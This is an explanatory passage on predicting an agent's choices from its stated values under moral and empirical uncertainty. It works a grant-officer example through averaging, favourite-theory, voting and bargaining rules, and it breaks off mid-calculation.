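# Predicting an agent's actions from its stated values under moral and empirical uncertainty

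## The question and an example

Predicting what an agent will do from its stated values involves moral philosophy, decision theory and psychology. The agent may be a person, an institution or an AI system. Its stated values are what it says matters to it and how much, expressed in words, ratings, rankings or answers to hypothetical choices. A predictor starts from those statements and tries to estimate the probability that the agent will take a given action.

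Agents are often unsure exactly what they value and exactly what their actions would cause, which makes it harder to predict their actions from their stated values. For example, a grant officer may doubt both whether animals matter morally and whether a campaign on their behalf would achieve anything. The predictor has to work out what someone with both doubts will do, relying mostly on what the officer says.

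### Ought, would and will

What an agent ought to do, what it would do if it followed its values, and what it will do are different questions that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that helps to distinguish them. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

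In one sense Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is in fact the cure. Philosophers call this the fact-relative "ought". In a belief-relative sense she ought to prescribe drug A, because that is the sensible choice for someone who believes what she believes. The encyclopedia entry gives a cure the value 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an average value of 0, against 90 for drug A. (There is also an evidence-relative "ought", which differs from the belief-relative one when Jill has misjudged her evidence.)

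The fact-relative answer is of little use to a predictor, because Jill cannot act on a fact she does not have. The belief-relative answer is closer to what a predictor needs, but it is still a verdict on her conduct. What she would do if she followed her values depends instead on the values she has, good or bad. If Jill wanted her patient dead, she would follow her values by gambling on B or C, though nobody would say that she ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* draws the same distinction in explaining that "value" in orthodox decision theory means value according to the agent in question. What Jill will actually do also depends on things other than her values. She may be tired, misread a label, or prescribe what her hospital always prescribes.

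Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's moral doubts affect what it ought to do. Externalists, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, hold that what an agent ought to do depends only on the true moral principles and its beliefs about non-moral facts. A predictor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even if the externalists are right, moral doubts may still influence what the agent does.

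### Moral and empirical uncertainty

A moral view is one complete way of valuing the options, such as "only human welfare counts". A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so an agent with credence 0.7 in a moral view thinks it 70% likely to be right. Choice-worthiness is a number for how good an option is according to one moral view. These terms come from the literature on moral uncertainty, particularly *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), which defines choice-worthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The book allows that some moral views only rank the options, without any meaningful measure of how much better one is than another, so a predictor who assigns numbers to such a view adds information that the view doesn't contain.

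Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right. For example, Alice has £20, which would buy her a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts, such as what an action will cause. Jill's uncertainty about the drugs is entirely of this kind. "Normative uncertainty" is a common name for moral uncertainty, and some authors call empirical uncertainty "descriptive", "factual" or "non-normative" uncertainty.

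Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, tested whether ordinary people feel the difference between moral and empirical uncertainty. In one study, 265 people described moral problems of their own and answered questions about what made them unsure. Their answers fell into three groups, two about facts (missing information and unclear consequences) and one about values. A second study, in which 402 people each judged eight prepared scenarios, confirmed the grouping. Making a scenario's facts less certain raised the scores for factual uncertainty, and adding a conflict between values raised the score for uncertainty about values, though each change also had a smaller effect on the other kind of score. A predictor can therefore ask an agent about the two kinds of uncertainty separately and expect the answers to be partly distinct.

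Theisen's results give less support to the idea of a credence in a moral view. In more than two thirds of cases, participants in a later study understood moral uncertainty as uncertainty about their own values or those of their culture. Most did not understand it as doubt about an objective truth. Someone who says "I'm 70% sure that only humans count" may therefore be reporting how firmly she holds a value rather than how likely she thinks it is to be true. The difference may not affect her behaviour, but the predictor should not assume that she means the likelihood of truth.

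### Mara's choice

Mara is an imaginary grant officer who can fund only one of two grants. When asked about her values, she says that human welfare matters most but that animals may count too. When questioned further, she gives a credence of 0.7 to T1, the view that only humans count, and 0.3 to T2, the view that animals count as well.

Grant A pays for a health programme, which she is sure will work. Grant B pays for a campaign to improve the lives of farm animals, and she gives it a 0.5 chance of working. The choice-worthiness of each result on each view is as follows.

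| | T1: only humans count (credence 0.7) | T2: animals count as well (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A, health programme | 10 | 10 |
| Grant B, if the campaign works (probability 0.5) | 0 | 100 |
| Grant B, if the campaign fails (probability 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose her doubts about animals are independent of her doubts about the campaign. Then, by her own estimates, Grant B has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of doing something worth 100 and a 0.85 chance of doing nothing of value. Grant A is certain to do something worth 10.

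The 10 and the 100 come from different moral views, so they don't automatically belong on the same scale. Mara's case is easy in this respect because both views give human welfare the same value, and T2 only adds the welfare of animals. The health programme can therefore serve as a fixed point for measuring everything else. Philosophers call this the common ground approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decisions says the approach looks limited in scope, because it offers no obvious way to compare views that share as little as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics do.

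Mara's case closely resembles one that MacAskill and colleagues describe. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne at a welfare level of 50, or Charlotte at a level of 100. Splitting it would save both at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. They argue that it would be morally reckless not to split the drug, even though splitting is slightly wrong on both views. Mara can't compromise in this way, because she can fund only one grant. She also has an empirical doubt, which Susan doesn't, because MacAskill and colleagues generally assume for simplicity that the agent knows the facts.

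A predictor should forecast Mara's decision using her probabilities, because she will decide on what she believes. A predictor who has studied similar campaigns may put the chance of success at 0.1, but should still use Mara's 0.5 unless she is about to read the same studies. Likewise, a predictor who is quite sure that animals don't count should still use her 0.3. The predictor's own uncertainty is about whether 0.3 is really her credence, whether she would stand by the 100, and how she handles being torn between the two views. A credence of 0.7 in T1 doesn't mean that she will pick Grant A with probability 0.7. Depending on how she weighs the two views, she might pick it nearly always or hardly ever.

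### The inputs to a forecast

The predictor uses five inputs to get from what Mara says to a probability of what she will do. Her values give the choice-worthiness of each grant on each moral view and her credence in each view. Her weighing rule takes her from several moral views to one evaluation or choice, and so determines how much the less credible view counts. She would favour Grant B if she averaged over the views, but Grant A if she followed the view she finds more likely. Her beliefs give the chance of each outcome if she makes a given grant. A choice model turns her evaluations into a probability for each grant, since people do not always choose the option they rate higher. The fifth input is the predictor's uncertainty about Mara, expressed as a set of hypotheses about her. Each hypothesis has its own forecast, and the predictor averages these forecasts.

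If the weighing rule is averaging, the first three inputs combine into a single sum. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* multiplies the probability of each possible outcome of a grant by its choice-worthiness under each moral view and by the credence in that view, then adds up the products.

Recording credence and choice-worthiness separately matters even though they end up multiplied together, because two people with the same product can choose differently. Suppose a colleague of Mara's is certain that animals matter, but only enough to make a successful campaign worth 30. Mara's average for a successful campaign is also 30 (0.3 × 100). If both of them average, they evaluate Grant B identically. If both follow the moral view they find most credible, Mara funds the health programme and her colleague funds the campaign, since a 50% chance of 30 is worth more than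 a certain 10. Theisen criticises current psychological research on moral dilemmas for missing this distinction. Its methods estimate how much weight a person gives to each of two competing considerations, but don't show whether a low weight comes from doubt about the consideration or from a settled opinion that it matters little.

### Prescribing and predicting

Most philosophical work on moral uncertainty is about how agents should choose. The central question for MacAskill and colleagues is how we ought to act when we are morally uncertain. They call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs as the decision-maker would prefer it. A conscientious agent, in their sense, tries its best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about serious wrongs than minor ones.

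That definition implies a prediction, but only about an idealised agent. To apply it to Mara, the predictor has to assume that she is sufficiently like that agent, and no argument about what she ought to do can establish that she is. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates how much the prediction depends on this assumption, using the example of a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the winnings but is unsure who most deserves them. If the winner didn't want to do the right thing, their credences about who deserves the money would be almost useless for predicting where it will go.

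The classic defence of predicting what an agent will do from what it ought to do is Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). In what Dennett calls the intentional strategy, the predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, works out what it ought to do in light of them, and predicts that it will do that. Dennett claims that this works with people "almost all the time", and supports the claim with everyday experience. For instance, anyone can see why it would be a bad idea to let individual Oxford colleges grant degrees whenever they liked, because it is easy to foresee what people would then have reason to do. This is reasonable evidence, but it isn't a measured rate of success, and in such cases the reasons mostly point one way, unlike Mara's. Dennett also concedes that reasoning from beliefs and desires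 yields a decision in many cases but not all, and that the predictor should start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as needed.

The hard part is deciding how far to revise, and there is little theory to help. Theisen found that models of how people actually choose under moral uncertainty were still largely missing. He also noted that when psychologists studied ordinary choices under uncertainty, they arrived at models such as prospect theory, which departs from the rules that decision theorists had prescribed. Models of how people choose under moral uncertainty could also depart from the prescribed rules.

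Weak evidence suggests that people may also not share the starting point of the prescriptive theories, that an agent's moral beliefs change what it ought to do. Theisen and a co-author asked 251 people to judge wrongdoers who sincerely held a mistaken moral view. Overall, learning of the mistaken view did not reduce participants' blame. If people don't share that starting point, Mara may not think that her 0.3 should count when she signs the form. But moral ignorance is an extreme case of moral uncertainty, and people who reject the theory still have to choose when they are unsure.

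None of this requires Mara to calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* presents the non-normative form of the standard model of choice as a claim that agents can be described as if they attached numerical utilities to the possible consequences of their acts. A forecast needs only this kind of description, so Mara's numbers could predict her well even if they don't describe anything real.

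They could also be more exact than anything she had in mind before somebody asked. Dennett considers what people say freely to be the best evidence of what they want, but he points out that language often makes them declare desires more specific than the ones they had. A diner who orders baked beans does not expect the waiter to ask how many, but after giving a number, the diner has some reason to stick to it in order to keep their word. Mara may have arrived at her 0.7 in the same way, and a predictor who heard her say it in front of her board might give it more weight than one who found it in a survey.

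## Turning stated values into numbers

Mara says that human welfare matters most but that animals may count too. To turn this into numbers such as 10 or 100, the predictor has to find out which considerations matter to her, how much of one she would give up for another, and how the numbers on one moral view relate to those on the other.

Even the first of these takes care, because "animals may count" could express a moral doubt or a factual one. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, gives a similar example in which someone may doubt whether the suffering of fish is as bad as a human's, or whether fish feel pain at all. If Mara is partly unsure whether hens suffer, that part of her doubt belongs with her factual beliefs, and a new study of hens could change it. The predictor can separate the two doubts by asking her to suppose that hens do suffer and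 then say whether their suffering matters.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose Mara says "humans first". She might mean that no benefit to animals, however large, outweighs any benefit to humans, in which case she will fund the health programme. Or she might mean only that one human counts for more than one animal, so enough animals could outweigh a few humans. MacAskill and colleagues describe a utilitarian view on which an animal's life is worth half a human's. On that view, 100 humans and 800 animals have a total value of 500, of which the animals contribute 400. Someone who holds this view could honestly say "humans first" and still give most of her budget to animals.

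A ranking of the possible results is more useful than a slogan, but the predictor also needs to know how much better one result is than another. On T2, a successful campaign comes first, the health programme second and a failed campaign last, whether a success is worth 11 or 1,000. Since the campaign has a 0.5 chance of failing, it is worth 5.5 on average in the first case and 500 in the second, against 10 for the health programme. Even if Mara were certain of T2, the predictor couldn't work out from the ranking alone which grant she would make.

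The predictor needs to know the size of the gaps in value between outcomes, and gambles are the usual way to measure them. The predictor asks Mara to suppose that animals do count, then asks what chance of success would make her indifferent between the campaign and the health programme. If a failure is worth 0 and the health programme 10, an answer of one in ten makes a success worth 100, and an answer of one in six makes it worth 60. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, those preferences determine every number except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Temperature scales involve the same choice, and Celsius and Fahrenheit make it differently.

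### Ways of asking

Few people have ready answers to questions about gambles, so predictors generally start with something easier.

Open statements are the best way to find out which considerations matter to an agent, because the agent can mention ones the predictor would not have thought of. They are a poor guide to how much each consideration matters, because the same words can often fit several different scales. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants an automated system to save as many people as possible. This could mean that the system is better the more often it saves the larger group, or that it is unacceptable if it ever fails to. They add that the person may not know which they meant.

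Rating questionnaires make different people's answers easier to compare. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, and how far they agree with certain moral statements. Researchers average the ratings into scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. Some people rate everything highly, so the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed the survey, recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their scores.

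Neither questionnaire provides a rate of exchange. A 6 for one value and a 3 for another doesn't mean that the respondent would give up two units of the second for one of the first, because the ratings are for values in general and not for any particular amount of them. The categories may also be too broad for the choice at hand. The care score in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire combines a statement about hurting a defenceless animal with statements about compassion and killing people, so two people with the same care score could disagree completely about Mara's grants. (How well such scores predict conduct is a separate question.)

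Asking people to rank values prevents them from rating everything highly. But someone who cares equally about two values has to rank one above the other, and someone who cares about one value ten times as much as the next gives the same ranking as someone who barely prefers it.

The last method is to offer hypothetical choices and estimate weights from the answers. The predictor might ask Mara to choose between grants in twenty pairs that differ in how many people and animals they help, how much they help them and how likely they are to work. A statistical model then gives each feature a weight so that its predictions match her answers as closely as possible. Of the four methods, only this one measures trade-offs directly. However, the weights are meaningful only relative to each other, because doubling all of them has the same effect on the model's predictions as making Mara more consistent.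 If she nearly always chooses the grant that helps more people, people might matter a great deal to her, or she might answer very consistently.

### What forced choices hide

Hypothetical choices usually force the respondent to pick one option. Flanigan and Si argue that this can misrepresent people who take several priorities seriously. In their model, a person adds up the evidence for each option separately. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference measures how clear the choice is.

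Suppose Mara is comparing two grants, and her priorities give a total of 0.5 in favour of one and 0.4 in favour of the other. When she compares two office printers, the totals are 0.15 and 0.05. The difference is 0.1 both times, so a standard model predicts that she will choose with equal confidence. But she may be torn between the grants and not care about the printers. Flanigan and Si call these states conflict and indifference. The distinction matters for prediction because an indifferent person will accept whatever is convenient, but a conflicted one may put off the decision, ask a colleague or look for a third option.

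The evidence that people do feel such conflict comes from transcripts of 20 interviews in an earlier study, in which each participant talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen participants showed signs of indecision, and 8 did so on at least two of the three choices. The figure of 18 probably overstates how many felt conflicted, since the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are normal when people think aloud, but the 8 who showed signs repeatedly are harder to dismiss.

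In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forcing an answer made the estimated weights less accurate if the simulated people resolved their indecision in ways the model didn't expect. The loss was large on some measures and modest on others. Letting the simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed. Real people may report it less reliably, but letting Mara answer "I can't decide" and asking her why takes almost no effort.

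A different problem arises when someone cares about the overall pattern of their decisions. Suppose Mara wants slightly more than half of her grants to go to humans and the rest to animals. She will favour humans if her last grant went to animals, and animals if it went to humans. When a predictor asks about a single grant without saying what else she has funded, these considerations nearly cancel out, leaving a slight preference for humans. Flanigan and Si show that a standard model can fit answers like this perfectly by treating her as always preferring humans. The model would then predict that she funds humans every time, which by her own standards is almost the worst pattern of grants.

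If Mara wanted an exactly even split, her answers might not reveal it. No number of such questions can recover the weight of a priority whose considerations cancel out exactly, according to a proof that assumes the respondent treats every possible pattern of other decisions alike. But Mara is more likely to have this year's grants in mind, and the predictor can make sure of it by telling her where the rest of the budget has gone.

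Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities in words, then interpreting their choices in light of what they said. They haven't yet tested this, but it is a sensible way to combine the methods, because the statements identify which priorities to look for in the choices, which then show how much each one matters.

### Putting two moral views on one scale

Gambles can determine the numbers within T1 and within T2, but each view still has its own unit. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare and now thinks they are equally valuable. He may have decided that animals matter more than he had thought, or that humans matter less because he no longer thinks being rational makes a creature's welfare more valuable. Both changes lead to the same trade-off between humans and animals, but they imply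 different views of how much is at stake.

The same ambiguity could reverse the forecast for Mara. On T2, the health programme is worth 10 and a successful campaign is worth 100. Dividing both numbers by ten would not change the choices of anyone certain of T2. But Mara is not certain of T2, and if she averages over her two views, the scale of T2's numbers affects the result. With the original numbers, Grant A has an expected choice-worthiness (the average over moral views, weighted by her credence in each) of 10 and Grant B has 15. With the smaller numbers, Grant A has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and Grant B has 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5. The predicted choice switches from Grant B to Grant A when T2's numbers are scaled below about 58% of their original size.

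Philosophers have proposed three main ways of finding a common unit. Structural accounts use only the pattern of numbers within each view. For example, Ted Lockhart proposed giving every view the same distance between its best and worst options, so that no view has more influence than another. For Mara's two grants, Grant A then scores 1 and Grant B scores 0 under T1, and the reverse under T2. The averages are 0.7 for Grant A and 0.3 for Grant B, and they would stay the same even if a successful campaign were worth a million. When there are only two options, this method ignores how much better each view rates one than the other, so the option favored by the more credible view always scores higher. Giving each view the same variance, a measure of how spread out its numbers are, has the same result.

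MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance as a way to decide between views that can't be compared, but they reject it as an account of how views compare. One of their objections uses the world of 100 humans and 800 animals. If a view that counts only humans must have the same range as one that also counts animals, the value of 100 humans on the second view falls from 100 to 20. Someone who came to care about animals would therefore have to care less about humans. That clearly doesn't have to happen, so a predictor shouldn't build it into the numbers.

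The common ground approach, which suits Mara's two views, requires the views to agree about something, not just to produce similar numbers. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, while utilitarians count equal benefits equally. MacAskill and colleagues show that if the predictor assumes both views place the same value on extending a sixteen-year-old's life by nine years, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the predictor instead makes that assumption about a sixty-four-year-old, it equals nearly twice as many.

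Tarsney's more modest proposal, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, is to identify groups of moral theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison. MacAskill and colleagues object that his argument is circular, because it requires the agent to believe already that a shared good, such as pleasure, is normally worth the same on each theory. This is hardly a problem for a predictor, because the predictor only needs to know whether the agent holds that belief, and can ask.

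On universal scale accounts, every moral view already has a place on a single scale of choice-worthiness. MacAskill and colleagues defend one such account. They point out that people compare wrongness across moral views all the time, for example when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong but now thinks it's outrageous. They suggest that we sometimes make these comparisons by the strength of people's preferences. That is convenient for a predictor, who could ask Mara how much she would mind learning that she had chosen wrongly according to each view.

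### The objection that no common scale exists

Some philosophers think all of these proposals fail. Their most general argument is that a moral view is only a ranking of options and gambles, which doesn't determine a unit of value, so it is meaningless to compare the sizes of units on different views. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would rule out some obvious comparisons. If two people agree about everything except whether animals matter morally, it would be strange to say that nobody can compare the value they place on a human life. They also argue that a moral view includes an explanation of why things matter, which can affect how much is at stake.

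Another argument against a common scale is that it lets one view swamp the others, even when the person thinks that view is very unlikely to be right. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and who could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but only by halving average happiness. On one natural scale, averaging over the two views recommends doing this unless the person is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what matters. MacAskill and colleagues reply that factual possibilities can swamp a decision in the same way. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody would have responded by treating the end of the world as less bad. Any problem therefore lies with averaging rather than with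 the scale. This is a good philosophical reply, but a predictor should still doubt that an ordinary person would act on the average in such a case.

The answer may also depend on what morality is. *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law* argues that these comparisons are impossible under moral realism, roughly the position that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. It argues that they are possible in principle under constructivism, which holds that moral truths depend on the standpoint of those who make moral judgments. Most of Theisen's participants understood moral uncertainty as uncertainty about their own values or their culture's. If Mara is like them, she may well have a single sense of what matters to her that covers both views, whether or not realism is true.

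A predictor does not need to resolve the dispute, because a forecast needs only the comparison the agent actually makes, if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues contrast two people, Abel and Beth, who are each unsure whether pleasure matters, or achievement, or both. Abel knows exactly how he would trade one for the other if both mattered, and he uses that rate to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does. Beth is certain that the two would be incomparable even if both mattered. Asking each of them about the case in which both matter would reveal this difference. Putting Beth's views on a common scale just because the mathematics allows it would be a mistake.

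If Mara is like Beth, the predictor needs a weighing rule that doesn't compare amounts. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several such rules, including following the most credible view and giving every view equal variance, can lead an agent through a series of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, on every view the agent takes seriously. That gives Mara a reason to avoid these rules, but it is only weak evidence that she does.

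### How far the numbers can move

Suppose Mara does compare amounts, human welfare is worth the same on both of her views, and she averages. The most doubtful number is then the 100. If she had said 60, Grant B's expected choice-worthiness would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 instead of 15. Grant A's would still be 10, so the predicted choice would change from the campaign (Grant B) to the health programme (Grant A).

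The change happens at 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67. This threshold depends on her credence in T2, which is also uncertain.

| Credence in T2 | Grant B if a success is worth 60 | Grant B if a success is worth 100 | Value of a success at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 15 | 67 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 20 | 50 |

Recording Mara's values as a single 100 would therefore be misleading. If her open statement suggests 100 and her hypothetical choices suggest anything from 60 to 120, the predictor should record a range of 60 to 120, along with the threshold of 67 at a credence of 0.3. Most of that range, the part above 67, favours the campaign. If the range were 80 to 150, its width would not affect the predicted choice at that credence, but it would at a credence of 0.2, where the threshold is higher.

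When a range includes the threshold, the most useful question tests the threshold directly. Someone who is certain that animals count and values a success at the threshold of 67 would be indifferent between the health programme and a campaign with a 15% chance of success. So the predictor can ask Mara to suppose that animals count, and ask whether she would give up the health programme for a campaign with that chance. If she would, she values a success at more than 67, and the predictor can say which grant she evaluates higher at a credence of 0.3 without knowing the exact value.

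## How an agent unsure of its values might weigh them

The threshold of 67 matters only if Mara averages over her two moral views, which she may not do. Philosophers have proposed several other weighing rules for people in her position, and under most of them she would fund the health programme. Four numbers are enough to work out each prediction. On T1, the health programme (Grant A) is worth 10 and the campaign (Grant B) is worth 0. On T2, the health programme is worth 10 and the campaign is worth 50, since it has a 0.5 chance of being worth 100.

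### Averaging over the views

An agent who maximises expected choice-worthiness picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average over its moral views. Writing C for credence and CW for choice-worthiness, the score of an option x is

C(T1) × CW1(x) + C(T2) × CW2(x) + …

Grant A scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. Grant B scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 = 15. Mara therefore funds the campaign, even though her estimates imply an 85% chance that it will do nothing of value.

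The main argument for averaging is that sensible people already handle factual doubts this way. Theisen gives the example of a truck driver who isn't sure whether anyone is standing in front of the truck. The driver should stay put even if the road turns out to be clear, because the harm would be so great if it weren't. Defenders of averaging think moral doubts call for the same caution. Theisen applies the rule to a gynaecologist who is 70% certain that a fetus has no moral status. Performing an abortion is worth 0 if the fetus has no moral status and −100 if it does, an average of −30. Refusing is worth −40 if the fetus has no moral status, because it denies the patient control over her own life, and 0 if it does, an average of −28. A gynaecologist who averages will refuse, despite thinking that the abortion is probably permissible. But changing the −40 to −50 would reverse the decision,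 so a forecast in a case this close is reliable only if the numbers are accurate.

In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that, for a one-off decision, any rational procedure picks the same options as some weighted sum of the views' numbers. The weights don't have to be the agent's credences, so knowing those credences isn't enough to predict the choice. Mara funds the campaign if T2 gets more than a fifth of the total weight and the health programme if T2 gets less, so she could rationally do either.

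Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues from very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is that this average, expected choice-worthiness, is undefined. If this is right, it is a serious problem for anyone advising Mara but a smaller one for anyone predicting her actions, since she can average her own numbers whether or not a philosopher could justify them.

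### When one view puts far more at stake

An agent that averages across moral views can end up acting on one it hardly believes, if that view assigns high enough stakes to the choice. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary firefighting robot, FROBO, which reaches a hallway in a burning building and has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a person has collapsed and will die without help. The left-hand room is shut, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are still inside.

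On a utilitarian view, FROBO should go left, because it can expect to save two people there and only one on the right. On a deontological view, which imposes a near-absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger, it should go right. FROBO's credence in each view represents the share of its stakeholders who support that view.

| | Utilitarian view (credence 0.99) | Deontological view (credence 0.01) | Expected choice-worthiness |
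|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

FROBO goes right, which conflicts with the view 99% of its stakeholders support. With these numbers, it would go right whenever its credence in the deontological view was above about 0.011%. The numbers are invented, but Szabo and colleagues argue that real moral commitments can be just as extreme. International law, for example, prohibits torture whatever the consequences.

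One reply, described in the previous section, is that remote factual possibilities can dominate a decision in the same way. Szabo and colleagues prefer to change the rule, and one of their proposals is to choose the option with the highest median evaluation. The agent lines up an option's evaluations from lowest to highest, weights each by its credence in the view that gives it, and takes the one in the middle. For FROBO the medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. For Mara they are 10 for Grant A and 0 for Grant B, so she funds the health programme. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is never fanatical. But when there are only two views, the median is the evaluation given by the more credible one, so the rule avoids fanaticism by ignoring the other view.

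Their other proposal, a trimmed mean, is a compromise: the agent discards the most extreme evaluations and averages the rest. If Mara discards a tenth of the weight at each end, Grant B still wins, 12.5 to 10. If she discards a fifth, Grant B's score falls to 8.3 and she funds the health programme. A predictor would therefore have to know how much she trims, and she probably could not say.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* attributes the problem to the numbers rather than the rule. It proposes replacing the value a theory assigns to an option with how strongly the agent would desire that option, supposing the theory is true. Someone could accept in theory that a duty is absolute without wanting to fulfil it thousands of times more than anything else. This approach suits prediction because an agent's desires are more likely than a theory's numbers to influence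 what it does. The gamble questions in the previous section already do roughly this, since they ask what Mara would give up supposing that animals count.

Mara's case is also much less extreme than FROBO's. She has a credence of 0.3 in T2, on which the campaign is worth five times as much as the health programme. Someone who would refuse to let a 1% credence determine the choice might be willing to average here.

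### Following the most credible view

A simpler rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to choose the option that is best according to the view with the highest credence. If T1 is that view, the score of an option x is CW1(x). Grant A scores 10 and Grant B scores 0, so Mara funds the health programme.

Someone might follow this rule because it avoids comparing amounts across views and keeps any improbable view from determining the choice. It also fits how some people call themselves utilitarians or libertarians and then try to act accordingly.

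The usual objection is that the rule ignores the stakes. If Mara's credences were 0.51 and 0.49, the campaign were certain to succeed and a success were worth a million on T2, under the rule she would still fund the health programme to gain the 10 on T1. A defender can reply that weighing the stakes requires a common scale, which some agents lack. This reply is fair for Beth, who thought that pleasure and achievement were incomparable, but it doesn't apply to Mara, who has a common scale and would have to ignore it. Theisen notes that philosophers have largely abandoned the rule, including some who used to defend it.

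The rule's result also depends on how finely someone divides the views. Suppose Mara's 0.7 in "only humans count" is made up of 0.25 in a view on which total human welfare matters, 0.25 in one that gives priority to the worst-off humans, and 0.2 in one based on human rights. All three favour the health programme. But T2, at 0.3, is now the most credible single view, so she funds the campaign, even though only the level of detail in describing her beliefs has changed.

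One reply is to treat views as the same if they never disagree about what to do. But the three human-centred views disagree about other grants, so they would remain separate. A better repair is to add up the credence in every view that favours each option, then choose the option most likely to be right. This gives the health programme 0.7 however finely the views are divided, but it still ignores the stakes. How the views are divided matters in practice for a predictor, because a questionnaire that lists four moral views may produce a different favourite from one that lists two.

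### Voting

MacAskill and colleagues think the right rule depends on how much information the moral views provide. They recommend averaging when the views share a scale. When the views don't, they use voting rules, with the agent's credence in each view replacing the number of voters. They compare this with factual uncertainty, where someone might maximise expected value if she knew the probabilities but choose the option with the best worst case if she had no idea of them.

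One proposal for views that only rank the options is the Borda rule. On each view, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that view, then adds up the results for each option. With two grants, the better one on each view scores 1 and the other scores −1. If the agent has credence 0.7 in a view that favors Grant A and 0.3 in one that favors Grant B, Grant A's total is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and Grant B's is −0.4.

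For views that measure the gaps between options but have no common unit, they use variance voting, the equal-variance method from the previous section. It turns T1's scores of 10 and 0 into 1 and −1, and T2's scores of 10 and 50 into −1 and 1. These match the Borda scores, as they always do when there are only two options and every view ranks one above the other. Both rules then amount to a majority vote weighted by credence, so Mara funds the health programme.

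Voting is attractive because it weights each view by its credence without requiring a comparison of the views' units. But under the Borda rule, adding options to the shortlist can change which of the original options wins. Suppose that Mara's shortlist also includes two weaker animal campaigns that would raise food prices for poor families, and that each view rates these two as equally good. T1 ranks them below both original grants because they harm people. T2 ranks them below the original campaign but above the health programme. The totals are now 1.2 for the health programme and 1.6 for the original campaign, so adding two options Mara would never choose makes her switch to the original campaign.

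If near-identical options share a single vote, the health programme wins again, by 0.8 to 0.6, but someone then has to decide which options are near-identical. A predictor who thinks Mara decides by something like a vote should find out what other options she is considering.

### Bargaining and dividing the money

So far Mara has had to choose one grant. If she could divide the money, she might look for a compromise that partly satisfies each view. The mathematician John Nash, who studied bargaining between people, devised a well-known formula for compromise. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses a version that raises each party's gain to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For a single agent, the moral views replace the parties and the agent's credences in those views replace the weights.

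Let s be the share of the money that goes to the campaign, and suppose that half the money does half the good. A division is then worth 10(1 − s) on T1. On T2 it is worth 10(1 − s) + 50s, which simplifies to 10 + 40s. If a failure to agree is worth 0 on both views, Mara chooses the s that maximises

[10(1 − s)]^0.7 × [10 + 40s]^0.3

The logarithm of this expression peaks at the same point and is easier to work with. Its slope is zero when

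0.7 ÷ (1 − s) = 12 ÷ (10 + 40s)

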